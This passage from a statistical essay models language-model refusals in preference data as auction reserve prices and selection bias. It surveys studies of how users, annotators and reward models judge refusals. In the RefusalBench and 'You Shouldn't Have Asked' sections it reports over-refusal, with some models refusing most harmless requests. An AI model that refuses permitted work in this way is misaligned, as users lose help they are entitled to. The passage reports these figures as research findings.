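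For larger N, a simple version of the calculation uses r, the number of prompts with all N candidates accepted divided by the number with N − 1 accepted. This ratio equals (1 − α)/(Nα), so α = 1/(1 + Nr). For example, if a log with four candidates per prompt has as many prompts with four accepted outputs as with three, r is 1 and α is 20%.

Log 2 adds one-sided pairs, so it is informative even with two candidates per prompt. If h is the share of prompts in the log with exactly one accepted output, the auction formula for the share of sales at the reserve price gives

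h = 2α/(1 + α), and α = h/(2 − h).

If we know N, log 3 makes these formulas unnecessary, because it also counts the prompts that lost every candidate.

### Two refusal regimes that produce the same log

We can't use the formula for log 2 if a dataset keeps the accepted output of a one-sided pair but doesn't record that there was a second candidate, because a lone output may then have been the prompt's only candidate.

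The table adapts Qi's numerical counterexample for second-price auctions to two refusal regimes with a threshold of 0.5. The numbers of prompts are chosen so that both logs are the same size.

| | First regime | Second regime |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent to the model | 1,200 | 1,125 |
| Candidates per prompt | Two for every prompt | One for 450 prompts, two for 675 |
| Range of rewards, all equally likely | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
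| Refusal share | 50% | 33% |
| Prompts with two accepted outputs | 300 | 300 |
| Prompts with one accepted output | 600 | 600 |
| Prompts with no accepted output, missing from the log | 300 | 225 |

In both regimes, the accepted rewards range evenly from 0.5 to 1, so neither recorded rewards nor more votes would separate the two logs.

Qi shows that these two regimes belong to a continuous family. Any refusal share α between 0% and 50% fits the data if the share of prompts with only one candidate is (2 − 4α)/(3 − 4α) and the range of rewards changes to match. For instance, at a refusal share of 10%, about 62% of prompts would have only one candidate.

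However, no share above 50% fits. If some prompts had three candidates, a large log would include some with three accepted outputs, so we can conclude that no prompt had more than two. One-sided results are then most informative about refusals if every prompt had two candidates, as the formula h/(2 − h) assumes. If we aren't sure of that, the formula still gives an upper limit on α.

The all-refused count separates the two regimes, because 25% of prompts are missing from the log in the first and 20% in the second. To see how it determines α, let u = α/(1 − α). Give each refused candidate a score of 1 and each accepted candidate a score of −u. The average score is α − u(1 − α), which is zero. If refusals are independent, the average product of the scores for a prompt's candidates is also zero, whether the prompt has one candidate or two. That product is 1 if the filter accepts none of them,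 −u if it accepts one, and u² if it accepts two. So

(share with none accepted) − u · (share with one) + u² · (share with two) = 0.

In the second regime, the three shares are 3/15, 8/15 and 4/15, and the equation becomes

4u² − 8u + 3 = 0.

Its solutions are u = 1/2 and u = 3/2, which correspond to refusal shares of 33% and 60%. We can rule out 60%. At that rate, the filter would accept both candidates on only 16% of the prompts that had two. Since 4/15 of all prompts have two accepted outputs, the share of prompts with two candidates would have to be (4/15)/0.16 = 5/3, which exceeds 1. In the first regime, the equation is u² − 2u + 1 = 0, and its only solution, u = 1, gives the correct refusal share of 50%.

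This calculation needs no record of N for individual prompts. It would fail if some prompts had no candidates, for example because the model crashed before writing anything, just as it would if some auctions attracted no interest.

### When refusals are correlated

Prompts differ in difficulty, so refusals are correlated in the pooled data even if the candidates for each prompt are independent draws.

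Suppose the filter refuses 20% of candidates on half of the prompts and 80% on the other half, just as the $50 reserve excludes different shares of bidders for items in better and worse condition. The true refusal share is 50%. With unlimited data, formulas that assume a single refusal probability give very different answers.

| Data | What the calculation uses | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Log 1, three candidates per prompt | Share of prompts with all three accepted | 24% |
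| Log 2, two candidates per prompt | Share of one-sided pairs | 32% |
| Log 3, two candidates per prompt | Square root of the share with both refused | 58% |
| Log 3, two candidates per prompt | Refused candidates divided by all candidates | 50% |

The estimates of α from Logs 1 and 2 are too low because hard prompts often lose so many candidates that they disappear from the logs. The square root estimate is too high because hard prompts account for most of the cases in which the filter refuses both candidates.

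For log 2 with two candidates, the error has a simple form. If the refusal probability has mean m and variance V across prompts, the formula h/(2 − h) returns

m − V/(1 − m).

Here m is 0.5 and V is 0.09, so the formula returns 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32. The estimate is always too low if prompts differ, and the error grows as refusals become more common.

An analyst can sometimes detect that refusal probabilities differ between prompts. With three candidates per prompt, log 2 contains prompts with one, two and three accepted outputs. In the example, the ratio of prompts with two accepted outputs to prompts with one implies an α of 50%, and the ratio of prompts with three to prompts with two implies 24%. If all prompts had the same refusal probability, the two estimates would agree in a large sample. The first estimate equals the true share only because the example is symmetric, so an analyst can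 use the comparison to detect the problem but not to correct it.

Log 3 can also be used to estimate how much the refusal probability varies across prompts. With two candidates per prompt, the share of prompts with both refused is the average of the squared refusal probability. In the example this share is 34%, and subtracting the square of the mean gives a variance of 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09, or a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

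Log 2 cannot fully replace log 3, however many candidates each prompt has. Suppose that each prompt has thousands of candidates and that the filter refuses 20% of them on every prompt in the log. The overall refusal share is 20% if there were no other prompts, but 60% if the filter also refused every candidate on an equally large group of prompts, none of which would appear in the log. Under a sharp cut on reward, a prompt is missing from the log whenever the best answer a model can write for it is below the threshold.

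### How auction economists handle hidden differences

*Unobserved heterogeneity* is economists' term for differences between items that bidders can see but the dataset doesn't record. *Identification of auctions with incomplete bid data* (Mbakop, 2021) gives the example of a used-car auction where bidders can see whether a car's body is in good, fair or bad condition. *Order Statistics Approaches to Unobserved Heterogeneity in Auctions* (Luo, Sang and Xiao, 2022) cites a study of eBay Motors which found that unobserved heterogeneity explained two thirds of the price variation left after accounting for the information in the listings.

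The usual solution is to treat several bids on the same item as separate measurements of its hidden quality. If all the bids on one car are high relative to those on similar cars, the car is probably in good condition. But datasets often contain only the top few bids, and these are related even when the items are identical, because the second-highest bid can't exceed the highest.

Mbakop avoids this problem by using a property of ranked draws. Once the second-highest of several independent draws is known, the highest provides no further information about the third-highest. With five ranked bids, the first, third and fifth are therefore independent among items of the same quality when the second and fourth are held fixed. Under a technical condition, these three bids are enough to separate a finite number of quality levels and identify the distribution of values for each. Three ranked bids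 are enough if the dataset also includes another variable related to quality. For second-price auctions, Mbakop extends the results to an unknown number of potential bidders, but the model assumes that no reserve price keeps bidders out.

Luo and colleagues allow quality to vary continuously and need only three bids with consecutive ranks. They split the range of bids into three parts and look at auctions in which the lowest of the three bids is in the bottom part, the middle one in the middle part and the highest in the top part. In these auctions, the bids are automatically in order, so the ranking no longer creates a relationship between them. They extend the result to binding reserve prices and apply it to judicial auctions in China, where the court set its reserve at 70% of the appraised value. They estimate that an ideal reserve for each item would have raised revenue by 5.81%, and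 that using the full appraised value as the reserve would have achieved almost all of that gain.

Freyberger and Larsen (2017), in *Identification in Ascending Auctions, with an Application to Digital Rights Management*, use the reserve price to infer an item's quality. In their model, a bidder's value is X + U, where X is the item's hidden quality and U is specific to the bidder. The seller also sees the quality and sets a reserve of X + W, where W is independent of X and U. If the reserve is public and hides low bids, two ranked bids point identify the distributions only when a condition on the ranges of the variables holds. Otherwise, the data only narrow the distributions to a set. Using data on used iPhones, they estimate that a US ban on unlocking phones lowered buyers' valuations of unlocked ones by about 27%.

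The rewards of outputs have a similar structure, where X is the part shared by all outputs for a prompt. But a filter's fixed threshold can't be used to measure X, because it doesn't vary with the prompt. The other two methods need several monetary bids from each auction. To apply them here, we would need several accepted outputs per prompt, each scored on a common scale. Ratings could supply such scores, but comparisons within a prompt cannot.

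### Unknown acceptance regions

A filter might also use a more complicated rule than a single threshold. *Truncated statistics* covers this case when each observation is a number or a list of numbers. Most of its results assume that the data followed a normal distribution before filtering, and show how much we need to know about the acceptance region to recover that distribution.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a normal distribution can be recovered if we can check whether any observation would have been accepted. A developer who still has the filter can do this by running it on new examples. The algorithm starts with the mean and covariance of the accepted data. It then repeatedly simulates an observation from its current estimate of the distribution, passes it through the filter, compares it with a real accepted observation, and adjusts the estimate to make simulated and real observations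 more alike. For d-dimensional data and a target error of ε, the required sample size grows roughly as d²/ε², which is also the best possible rate when no data are missing.

If the acceptance region is unknown and may have any form, recovery is impossible, even in one dimension with unlimited data. Suppose two models have normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 2. The areas under their density curves overlap by about 32%. A filter for the first model can accept a fraction of the outputs at each reward level so that only the overlap remains, and a different filter can do the same for the second model. Both filters accept 32% of candidates, and the accepted rewards have the same distribution. The proof by Daskalakis and colleagues uses randomly drawn acceptance regions to thin the two distributions in this way.

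This construction requires filters that switch between accepting and refusing over tiny changes in reward. Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, show that ruling out such filters makes the problem solvable. They measure the complexity of a family of regions by its VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the family can produce every pattern of acceptance and refusal. The VC dimension is 1 for a single threshold and 2k for a union of k intervals. The required sample size grows roughly as VC/ε + d²/ε², so not knowing the region requires little extra data when the region is simple.

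The method tries many normal distributions. For each one, it finds the region in the family that contains all the accepted observations and has the smallest probability under that distribution. It then picks the pair that best fits the data. In many dimensions, there are far too many distributions to try for the method to be practical. Kontonis and colleagues also give a faster algorithm for normal distributions with uncorrelated components, whose running time depends on how much of the distribution lies near the region's boundary. Some dependence on the region's complexity is unavoidable. They construct a family of regions for which any method needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, d, just to estimate the mean to within one standard deviation.

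Later work has mostly concerned computing time and more general distributions. *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2024) covers all normal distributions and some other families, including products of exponential distributions. It gives the first algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε when the region is unknown, for regions that are boxes or *halfspaces* (everything on one side of a flat boundary). *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) extends efficient estimation to regions defined by any combination of a fixed number of halfspaces.

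The halfspace result is relevant to a sharp cut on reward. Suppose each output is represented by d features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. A filter that refuses outputs with reward below t then accepts a halfspace of feature vectors, which is unknown if the weights or the threshold are unknown. An accepted-only log contains no rewards, but we can calculate the features of accepted outputs from their text, which is in the log. If the features of all candidates are jointly normal, we can recover the refusal share from the distribution of accepted features, without human votes.

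Liu and colleagues do this calculation with much less data and computation. By their account, the method of Lee and colleagues needs at least on the order of d³ observations and, if implemented directly, d¹⁰ steps. Their method applies the skewness argument in the direction where the data are most lopsided. It needs on the order of d² observations and about d^3.25 steps, which matches the best known methods for complete data. They also show how to recover the direction of the boundary, here the relative weights of the features in the reward. Human comparisons provide a separate estimate of those weights, so a mismatch between the two estimates would be evidence against the assumptions.

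This application to preference logs is a derivation, and real features may well violate the assumption of normality. Any skewness from other causes would look like the effect of refusals. The method is also sensitive to errors in the data. Liu and colleagues prove that a modified version can tolerate some corrupted observations, but the permitted fraction shrinks almost in proportion to 1/d.

*Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (Kouridakis, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) allows features that are not normal, as long as extreme values are rare. In its model, an outcome equals a weighted sum of features plus normal noise, and we see a case only if its outcome falls in one of at most k unknown intervals. Astronomical surveys can work like this, because several stages of processing may each remove stars in a different range of brightness. The algorithm first estimates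 the intervals and then the weights, in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. It requires that at least some fixed fraction of cases be accepted and that the accepted cases vary in every direction of the feature space. The paper proves that the second condition is necessary and cites an earlier proof for the first.

If the outcome is a numerical rating, these estimates can also be used to calculate the refusal share. The weights and intervals give the probability that a candidate with given features passes the filter. If that probability is 25%, each accepted output with those features represents four candidates on average, three of which the filter refused. Adding these numbers over the log gives the total number of candidates, and therefore the share refused. The weighting step is standard, but the paper doesn't apply it to refusals. The total is reliable only if every kind of candidate has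 some chance of acceptance, and candidates with a very small chance make it unstable. It also depends on the assumption that the noise is normal, which determines the estimated chance of refusal for given features.

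## How do refusals enter real preference data?

A model that refuses usually writes a short message saying it can't or won't help. Annotators can compare this message with another output as they would any other text, so it may well end up in a preference dataset. The dataset still lacks the answer the model would have given if it hadn't refused.

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains many refusals. Each of its roughly 169,000 pairs has a "chosen" response, which won the comparison, and a "rejected" one, which lost. A rejected response need not be a refusal. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) report that refusals make up about 72% to 73% of both the chosen and the rejected responses.

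If these figures are right, refusals must win about as often as they lose against ordinary answers, because the two shares match and pairs with two refusals add equally to both. At least 44% of pairs must also contain two refusals, because the shares add up to about 144%.

The true level may be lower, however. The paper doesn't explain how refusals were detected, and its own sample of the data includes responses that are easy to mistake for refusals. One expresses doubt about being able to help "exactly" but then suggests a prank with dog poop. Another begins with "No, sorry!" but then defends a list of pranks. A detector that searches for such phrases would count both as refusals.

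### How people judge refusals

In experiments, people usually like refusals less than any kind of answer. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people each rate eight chatbot replies. The researchers gave each person a request and a reason for making it. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for ways to offend people. The reply was one of five kinds:

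- a full answer
- a partial answer, with general information but no usable details
- a redirection to a safer topic
- a refusal with an explanation
- a flat refusal.

Full answers got the best ratings and flat refusals generally the worst. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. Whether people were given a harmless or a malicious reason for asking made almost no difference on average, although those given a malicious reason reacted more negatively to refusals. They were playing a role, so people with real malicious aims might react differently.

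*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies refusals caused by a lack of knowledge. In the experiment, 599 people in the United States each saw 18 factual questions with a mix of true and false answers. In some groups, two or four of the replies said only that the AI was unable to answer. People gave these refusals an average satisfaction score of 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but had no significant effect when there were four. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

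This experiment also shows why we need to separate a refusal message from the answer it replaces. The researchers had a true and a false answer ready for every question, and they used the same refusal message in place of either. The low score therefore measures how people feel about the message, not the quality of the withheld answer. Ordinary preference datasets don't include the withheld answer, so nobody can check it.

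Public votes also go against refusals. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), users enter a prompt, see replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these pairs with a classifier that separates refusals on ethical grounds from refusals due to missing abilities or information. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, Pasch found that ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, while standard replies won 36%. Both figures can be below 50% because users can vote for a tie. Kireyev points out that this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between prompts. Some of the gap may therefore come from the kind of prompt that leads to a refusal.

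Refusals lose badly on Chatbot Arena but roughly break even in HH-RLHF. One likely reason is that HH-RLHF includes comparisons about harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and a refusal can win on harmlessness while losing on helpfulness. The reward of a refusal message therefore depends on what the annotators were judging.

Annotators also disagree about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and recorded their causes, often more than one per pair. A choice between answering and refusing was a cause in 5% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, another 20% involved two different refusals, for instance one that challenges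 the premise of a question and one that apologises first.

### How reward models score refusals

Developers often use a reward model or another language model instead of people to judge outputs. These models score refusals differently from people and from each other.

Zheng and colleagues had five reward models and GPT-4o score their five kinds of reply. Partial answers, which people preferred to every other kind of refusal, often scored lowest among the refusals. Several of the models gave flat refusals the top score when the prompt included a malicious reason. On requests that looked harmful on the surface, two reward models always ranked the full answer first, while others ranked it lower.

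The differences were already large among older reward models. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a test that includes some prompts a model should refuse and others that only sound dangerous. The table shows how often three reward models preferred the right kind of response.

| Reward model | Preferred refusing when it should | Preferred answering when it should |
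|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 81% | 42% |
| UltraRM-13b | 66% | 95% |

The Qwen model tended to score refusals above answers even for harmless prompts, while UltraRM tended to favor answers even for harmful ones. If a developer generates several candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest reward score, the share of refusals among the kept responses will depend heavily on the reward model.

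Newer reward models usually prefer refusals when they should. The safety section of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 450 prompts, each with one response that refuses and three that comply. The leading reward models picked the refusal 88% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But since refusing is always correct in this section, a reward model that favoured refusals everywhere would also score highly.

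Zhang and colleagues examined pairs of one answer and one refusal on which annotators disagreed. A language model judge preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time, with ties in the rest. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch found that such judges rate ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users do. These findings are compatible because users rarely vote for refusals, so a judge may usually prefer the answer and still rate refusals more favourably than users do.

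### How current models decline

Models can decline in several ways, some of which are hard to recognise as refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines how models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o respond to requests that often lead to refusals. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. The refusal rate is therefore 79% if partial answers count as compliance and 83% otherwise.

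Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% referred to a policy and 1% to a lack of ability. The mix depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and returned an error instead of a message from the model.

Partial answers were also uncommon in the nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. They may become more common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites OpenAI's 2025 work on "safe completions", in which a model tries to give as much help as its safety rules allow instead of choosing between a full answer and a refusal. In a preference dataset, a safe completion looks like an ordinary accepted output, so a refusal detector may not flag it even though the model left out details.

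Refusal rates differ widely between current models. On *RefusalBench*, a leaderboard for biology prompts, nine models refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates on harmless requests range from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. A dataset that combines outputs from several models therefore mixes very different refusal policies.

The refusal rate can also vary for a single model. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes another test, also called RefusalBench, with 166 prompts from categories that models typically refuse. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except in three categories, including self-harm, where refusals raise the score. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 with reasoning on and 43.2 with it off, so users can change how often it refuses by changing this setting. Developers can change the rate too. Kireyev found that the overall refusal rate in some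 of the largest samples of chatbot conversations tripled during data collection.

### Where outputs disappear

An output can go missing at several points between a user's idea for a prompt and the finished dataset.

The first loss of data can happen before the model replies, because a user who expects a refusal may choose a safer prompt or a different model. *User preferences for large language model refusals* uses LMArena votes to estimate a statistical model of whether users enter risky prompts and which reply they prefer, given that some models may refuse. It finds that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones. If users adapt to this, a provider's own logs will contain fewer risky prompts than users want to send, and its refusal counts will omit the prompts they never sent.

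Next, the model may decline and return a message instead of an answer, and the dataset may keep that message. A separate filter may also block the prompt or the output, possibly leaving only an error code, which a pipeline that saves text could easily discard. Public datasets generally don't reveal how often this happens. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that available datasets typically contain prompts, responses and a label for the preferred response. Detailed records of how tasks reached annotators are often missing, though developers may keep fuller records internally.

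The people who build the dataset may then remove refusals on purpose. Zephyr-7b-alpha and Zephyr-7b-beta, two open chat models, differ only in how their developers filtered a preference dataset called UltraFeedback. Lambert and colleagues link the removal of refusals to a drop in the RewardBench safety score, from 74.3 for alpha to 61.0 for beta. The chat score rose from 91.6 to 95.3. A developer who cares mainly about helpfulness therefore has a reason to remove refusals.

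Other filters remove refusals as a side effect. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement between annotators, which would include pairs where some wanted an answer and others a refusal. Leaving these pairs out also removes evidence about the distribution of tastes across people. Oprea and Bâra drop pairs whose two responses are identical, which would remove any prompt to which a model gave the same stock refusal twice. The public version of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, omits those that a moderation system flagged. Kireyev used a restricted version that keeps the flagged conversations, because they contain most of the prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

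Finally, the user may leave. Ordinary chatbots show one reply at a time, so users can't compare replies side by side. Developers can still learn from what users do next, but a refusal may end the conversation.

Kireyev measured this effect for 15 models, using WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. The method relies on randomness in how models write. In one example, Vicuna-13b received the same request for a gangster's speech in two conversations. The user left after it refused in one and carried on after it complied in the other. The study compares many similar prompts in this way and adjusts statistically for their content and riskiness.

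Thirteen combinations of model and conversation pool had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment changes the estimates a lot for some models. Koala-13b users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early anyway. The estimates would still be wrong if some unmeasured feature of the prompts affected both refusals and departures.

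These departures change the mix of replies in the data only modestly. Suppose a model refuses 20% of prompts, and that 40% of users continue after an answer but only 30% after a refusal. If the developer keeps only the conversations that continue, refusals make up 16% of the first replies instead of 20%. (The numbers are invented, but a gap of 10 points is within Kireyev's range.)

Some users try again after a refusal. In the GPT-3.5-turbo conversations with risky prompts, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which made the model generate another reply. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. A dataset that kept only the last reply to each request would lose any earlier refusals.

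### Which log does each dataset resemble?

Of the three logs described earlier, the first contains only accepted pairs, the second adds one-sided pairs, and the third also counts prompts with no accepted output. Real datasets rarely mark refusals, but an analyst can often find them in the text. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), which analyses refusals in training datasets, defines a refusal by what the recorded output contains. It distinguishes this from predicting whether a model should refuse, which requires only the prompt. Classifying recorded outputs can't detect an output that nobody saved, and predicting from the prompt involves a judgment about what models ought to do.

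Once the analyst has labelled every response, a pair with one refusal becomes a one-sided pair, and a pair with two refusals counts as all-refused. The analyst can set aside the votes on refusal messages, which are extra information about the messages.

| Dataset | What remains of a refusal | Closest log |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Messages on either or both sides of a pair | Log 3 |
| MultiPref | Messages on either or both sides, with four annotators per pair | Log 3 |
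| HelpSteer2, original release | Messages, except in pairs with high disagreement | Log 2, with gaps |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Messages, with a user's vote | Log 3 if the data include pairs with two refusals, otherwise log 2 |
| UltraFeedback without refusals | Nothing | Log 1 |
| WildChat, restricted version | Messages, but no paired comparisons | None, though refusals can be counted |
| WildChat, public version | Messages, except in flagged conversations | None, and the count is incomplete |

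A private pipeline that saves only outputs that pass a filter would also produce log 1. Kireyev's study is unusual in publishing a refusal label for each conversation. For most of the other datasets, analysts have to label refusals themselves, and labeling errors affect the count. The two automated judges in Kireyev's study agreed on 89% of first replies. If a judge mislabels 5% of refusals and 5% of answers, a true refusal share of 10% will appear as 14%, because there are many more answers to mislabel.

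Even the datasets closest to log 3 include only refusals that left a message. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 responses, including 200 refusal messages, and a filter silently blocked another 100 outputs. The recorded refusal share is 20%, but the true share is 300 out of 1,100, or 27%. If silent blocking is the only loss, the recorded share is a lower limit on the true share. If the developer also discarded ordinary answers, for example because they were too short, the recorded share could be too high.

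## What changes when the threshold is a model's refusal policy?

A reserve price screens each bidder's value against a fixed sum of money. A refusal policy may depend on an output's estimated harm instead of its reward, and it may also depend on who is asking. The model may refuse a request once and grant it another time, and the policy may change whenever the developer retrains the model. Some of these differences distort only the distribution of reward over outputs, while others also bias the votes on accepted pairs.

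### Refusing on a different score

Suppose a filter gives each candidate output a safety score and refuses those that score below 0. If reward and safety score both follow a standard normal distribution, with correlation ρ, the filter refuses half of the candidates. The accepted outputs then have an average safety score of 0.798 and an average reward of 0.798ρ.

If ρ is 1, the two scores are the same and the filter works like a reserve price. Every refused output has a lower reward than every accepted one, so the auction identity F(v) = α + (1 − α)G(v) holds. If ρ is 0, the accepted outputs are a random sample of all candidates. Half of them have a reward below 0, so the identity gives F(0) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but the true value is 0.5.

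| Correlation ρ | Average accepted reward | Accepted outputs with reward below 0 | F(0) from the auction identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 14% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 | 0.00 | 50% | 75% |
| −0.5 | −0.40 | 67% | 83% |

The true F(0) is 50% in every row. Negative correlations are plausible for dangerous requests, where the most complete answer may be both the one people like best and the one that could do the most harm.

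The method that infers the refusal share from the skewness of accepted rewards does even worse. The filter refuses half of all candidates at correlations of both 0.9 and 0.5. At 0.9, the accepted rewards have a skewness of about 0.47, and the method would estimate a refusal share of 10%. At 0.5, the skewness is 0.04 and the estimate would be about 0.1%.

Counting refusals still gives the correct share of outputs refused, whatever score the filter uses, but that share no longer determines where the refused outputs fall in the reward distribution. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018), which studies wages in the UK, explains the problem by counting unknowns. For any level v, the data provide the share of cases accepted and the share of accepted cases at or below v. The model has three unknowns, which are the acceptance rate, the share F(v) of all cases at or below v, and the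 correlation between the outcome and acceptance. Suppose the filter refuses half of all candidates and a third of the accepted ones have a reward below 0. The true F(0) could be 33% with no correlation, 50% with a correlation of 0.5, or 67% with a perfect correlation.

When a filter uses a score that isn't perfectly correlated with reward, some outputs with very low rewards get through, so people can compare them with better ones. This is an advantage over a threshold on reward itself, which works like a reserve price and removes all the outputs below it.

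Auction economists have studied a similar problem. *Partial Identification in Auctions with Selective Entry* (Gentry and Li, 2010) analyses a model in which potential bidders see only an imperfect signal of the item's value to them before they decide whether to pay the cost of entering. The paper cites an estimate that only about 28% of the firms that obtained the plans for mowing contracts in Texas went on to bid.

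Most earlier work assumed one of two extremes about what bidders know before entering. In Samuelson's 1985 model, they know their values exactly, so those with the highest values enter, which corresponds to a correlation of 1 in the filter example. In Levin and Smith's 1994 model, they know nothing specific, so entrants are a random sample and the correlation is 0. Gentry and Li show that the general model is not identified, because nobody records the signals bidders receive before entering. Variation in how selective entry is can bound the answer, and the bounds may shrink to a point if selectivity varies continuously.

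Variation in a filter's cutoff helps identify the rewards of some refused candidates. If the filter lowers its cutoff so that it refuses 40% of candidates instead of 50%, we can compare the accepted outputs before and after the change to infer the rewards of the 10% that now get through. We still can't infer the rewards of candidates that the filter refuses at both settings.

### Heckman's selection model

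The standard way to model selection on a second score comes from labour economics. Economists who study women's wages see them only for women who have jobs, and the decision to work depends on more than the wage. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a famous article in 1979, treats this as a problem of a missing variable. Applied to outputs, the model has two equations:

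reward = a + bx + v

accept if cz + e ≥ 0.

Here x and z are recorded features of the prompt and output. The errors v and e stand for everything else that affects reward and acceptance. They are jointly normal with mean 0, e has a standard deviation of 1, and κ is their covariance. The average reward of accepted outputs with given features is then

a + bx + κ·φ(cz)/Φ(cz).

The last term is the selection bias. Its ratio φ/Φ is 0.35 when the filter refuses 20% of candidates, 0.80 when it refuses 50%, and 1.40 when it refuses 80%. If κ is zero, refusals don't bias the average. Truncation on reward is the limiting case in which both equations use the same features and the same error.

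Heckman's estimator has two steps. The first uses both accepted and refused cases to estimate how the probability of acceptance depends on z, and calculates the ratio for each accepted case. The second regresses the accepted outcomes on x and the ratio. To apply this to model outputs, an analyst would have to use ratings or some other measure of reward on a common scale as the outcomes.

A log of only accepted outputs is a truncated sample, so it lacks the refused cases that the first step requires. Heckman notes that the difference between truncation and censoring stops mattering if the analyst knows the probability of inclusion from another source.

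Bloom and Killingsworth (1984), in *Correcting for Truncation Bias Caused by a Latent Truncation Variable*, derive a maximum-likelihood method for truncated samples, where the outcomes and features of excluded cases are unrecorded and the score that decided inclusion is unobserved. The method assumes a formula for the joint distribution of the errors, so the estimated refusals depend on that formula, much as the estimates for Galton's horses did.

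Even with a record of refusals, selection can make an irrelevant feature seem important. Suppose a filter refuses 50% of programming answers that contain the word "kill", as in killing a process, and 20% of otherwise similar answers that say "stop". The choice of word has no effect on reward, which averages 0 in both groups before filtering, and κ is 0.5. The accepted "kill" answers then have an average reward of 0.40, and the accepted "stop" answers 0.17. An analyst who ignored the filter would conclude that people like the word "kill". Heckman gives a similar warning about wages. If having children affects whether women work, data on working women may show a link between children and wages even if children have no effect on what employers offer.

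If we know that the word affects refusals but not reward, we can correct the bias. The two averages give two equations, a + 0.80κ = 0.40 and a + 0.35κ = 0.17, so κ ≈ 0.5 and a ≈ 0. Economists call this knowledge an *exclusion restriction* because it excludes a variable from the reward equation. Without it, the two averages could also mean that refusals cause no bias and people actually prefer "kill".

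The calculation also assumes that κ is the same for both groups of answers. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* makes a similar assumption explicit. It requires that the excluded variable affect neither the outcome nor the local link between the outcome and selection. The first condition alone isn't enough for point identification.

*Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (Kim and Lee, 2025) shows that an analyst sometimes needs neither an excluded variable nor normal errors. The main condition is that the selection bias depends on the features only through the probability of acceptance. Suppose a filter refuses 30% of 50-word answers, 30% of 800-word answers and fewer of those in between. Under this condition, the bias is the same at 50 and 800 words, so the difference in average rating between accepted answers of those two lengths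 is the effect of length.

The condition would fail if the filter refused short answers for being useless and long ones for being dangerous, because the recorded answers would then differ in quality for reasons unrelated to length. Kim and Lee's method also estimates only the effects of features. It can't separate the constant a, which determines the average reward over all candidates, from the selection bias. They note that other methods can recover the constant with an exclusion restriction and an argument called "identification at infinity", which uses cases almost certain to be selected. For a refusal policy, those would be kinds of output it almost never refuses.

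### When refusal depends only on the text

Selection on a second score distorts the distribution of reward, but it need not distort the votes on any particular pair. Suppose the policy looks only at the prompt x and the outputs y and y'. Let A be the event that it accepts both outputs, and L the event that the person assigned to the pair prefers y. By Bayes' rule,

P(L | x, y, y', A) = P(A | L, x, y, y') · P(L | x, y, y') / P(A | x, y, y').

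Since the policy takes no account of who votes or how, P(A | L, x, y, y') equals P(A | x, y, y'). The two terms cancel, leaving

P(L | x, y, y', A) = P(L | x, y, y').

The labels on accepted pairs are therefore unbiased. If 75% of people prefer y to y', then y gets 75% of the votes on that pair in an unlimited log, even if the policy refuses almost everything else. This holds whether the policy uses a reward threshold, a harm classifier, or a list of banned words.

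This is consistent with the "kill" and "stop" example, where the selection bias came from features that the filter used and the analyst left out. A reward model that reads the full text can avoid this bias, but one that reduces each output to a few features may not, even though every label is unbiased.

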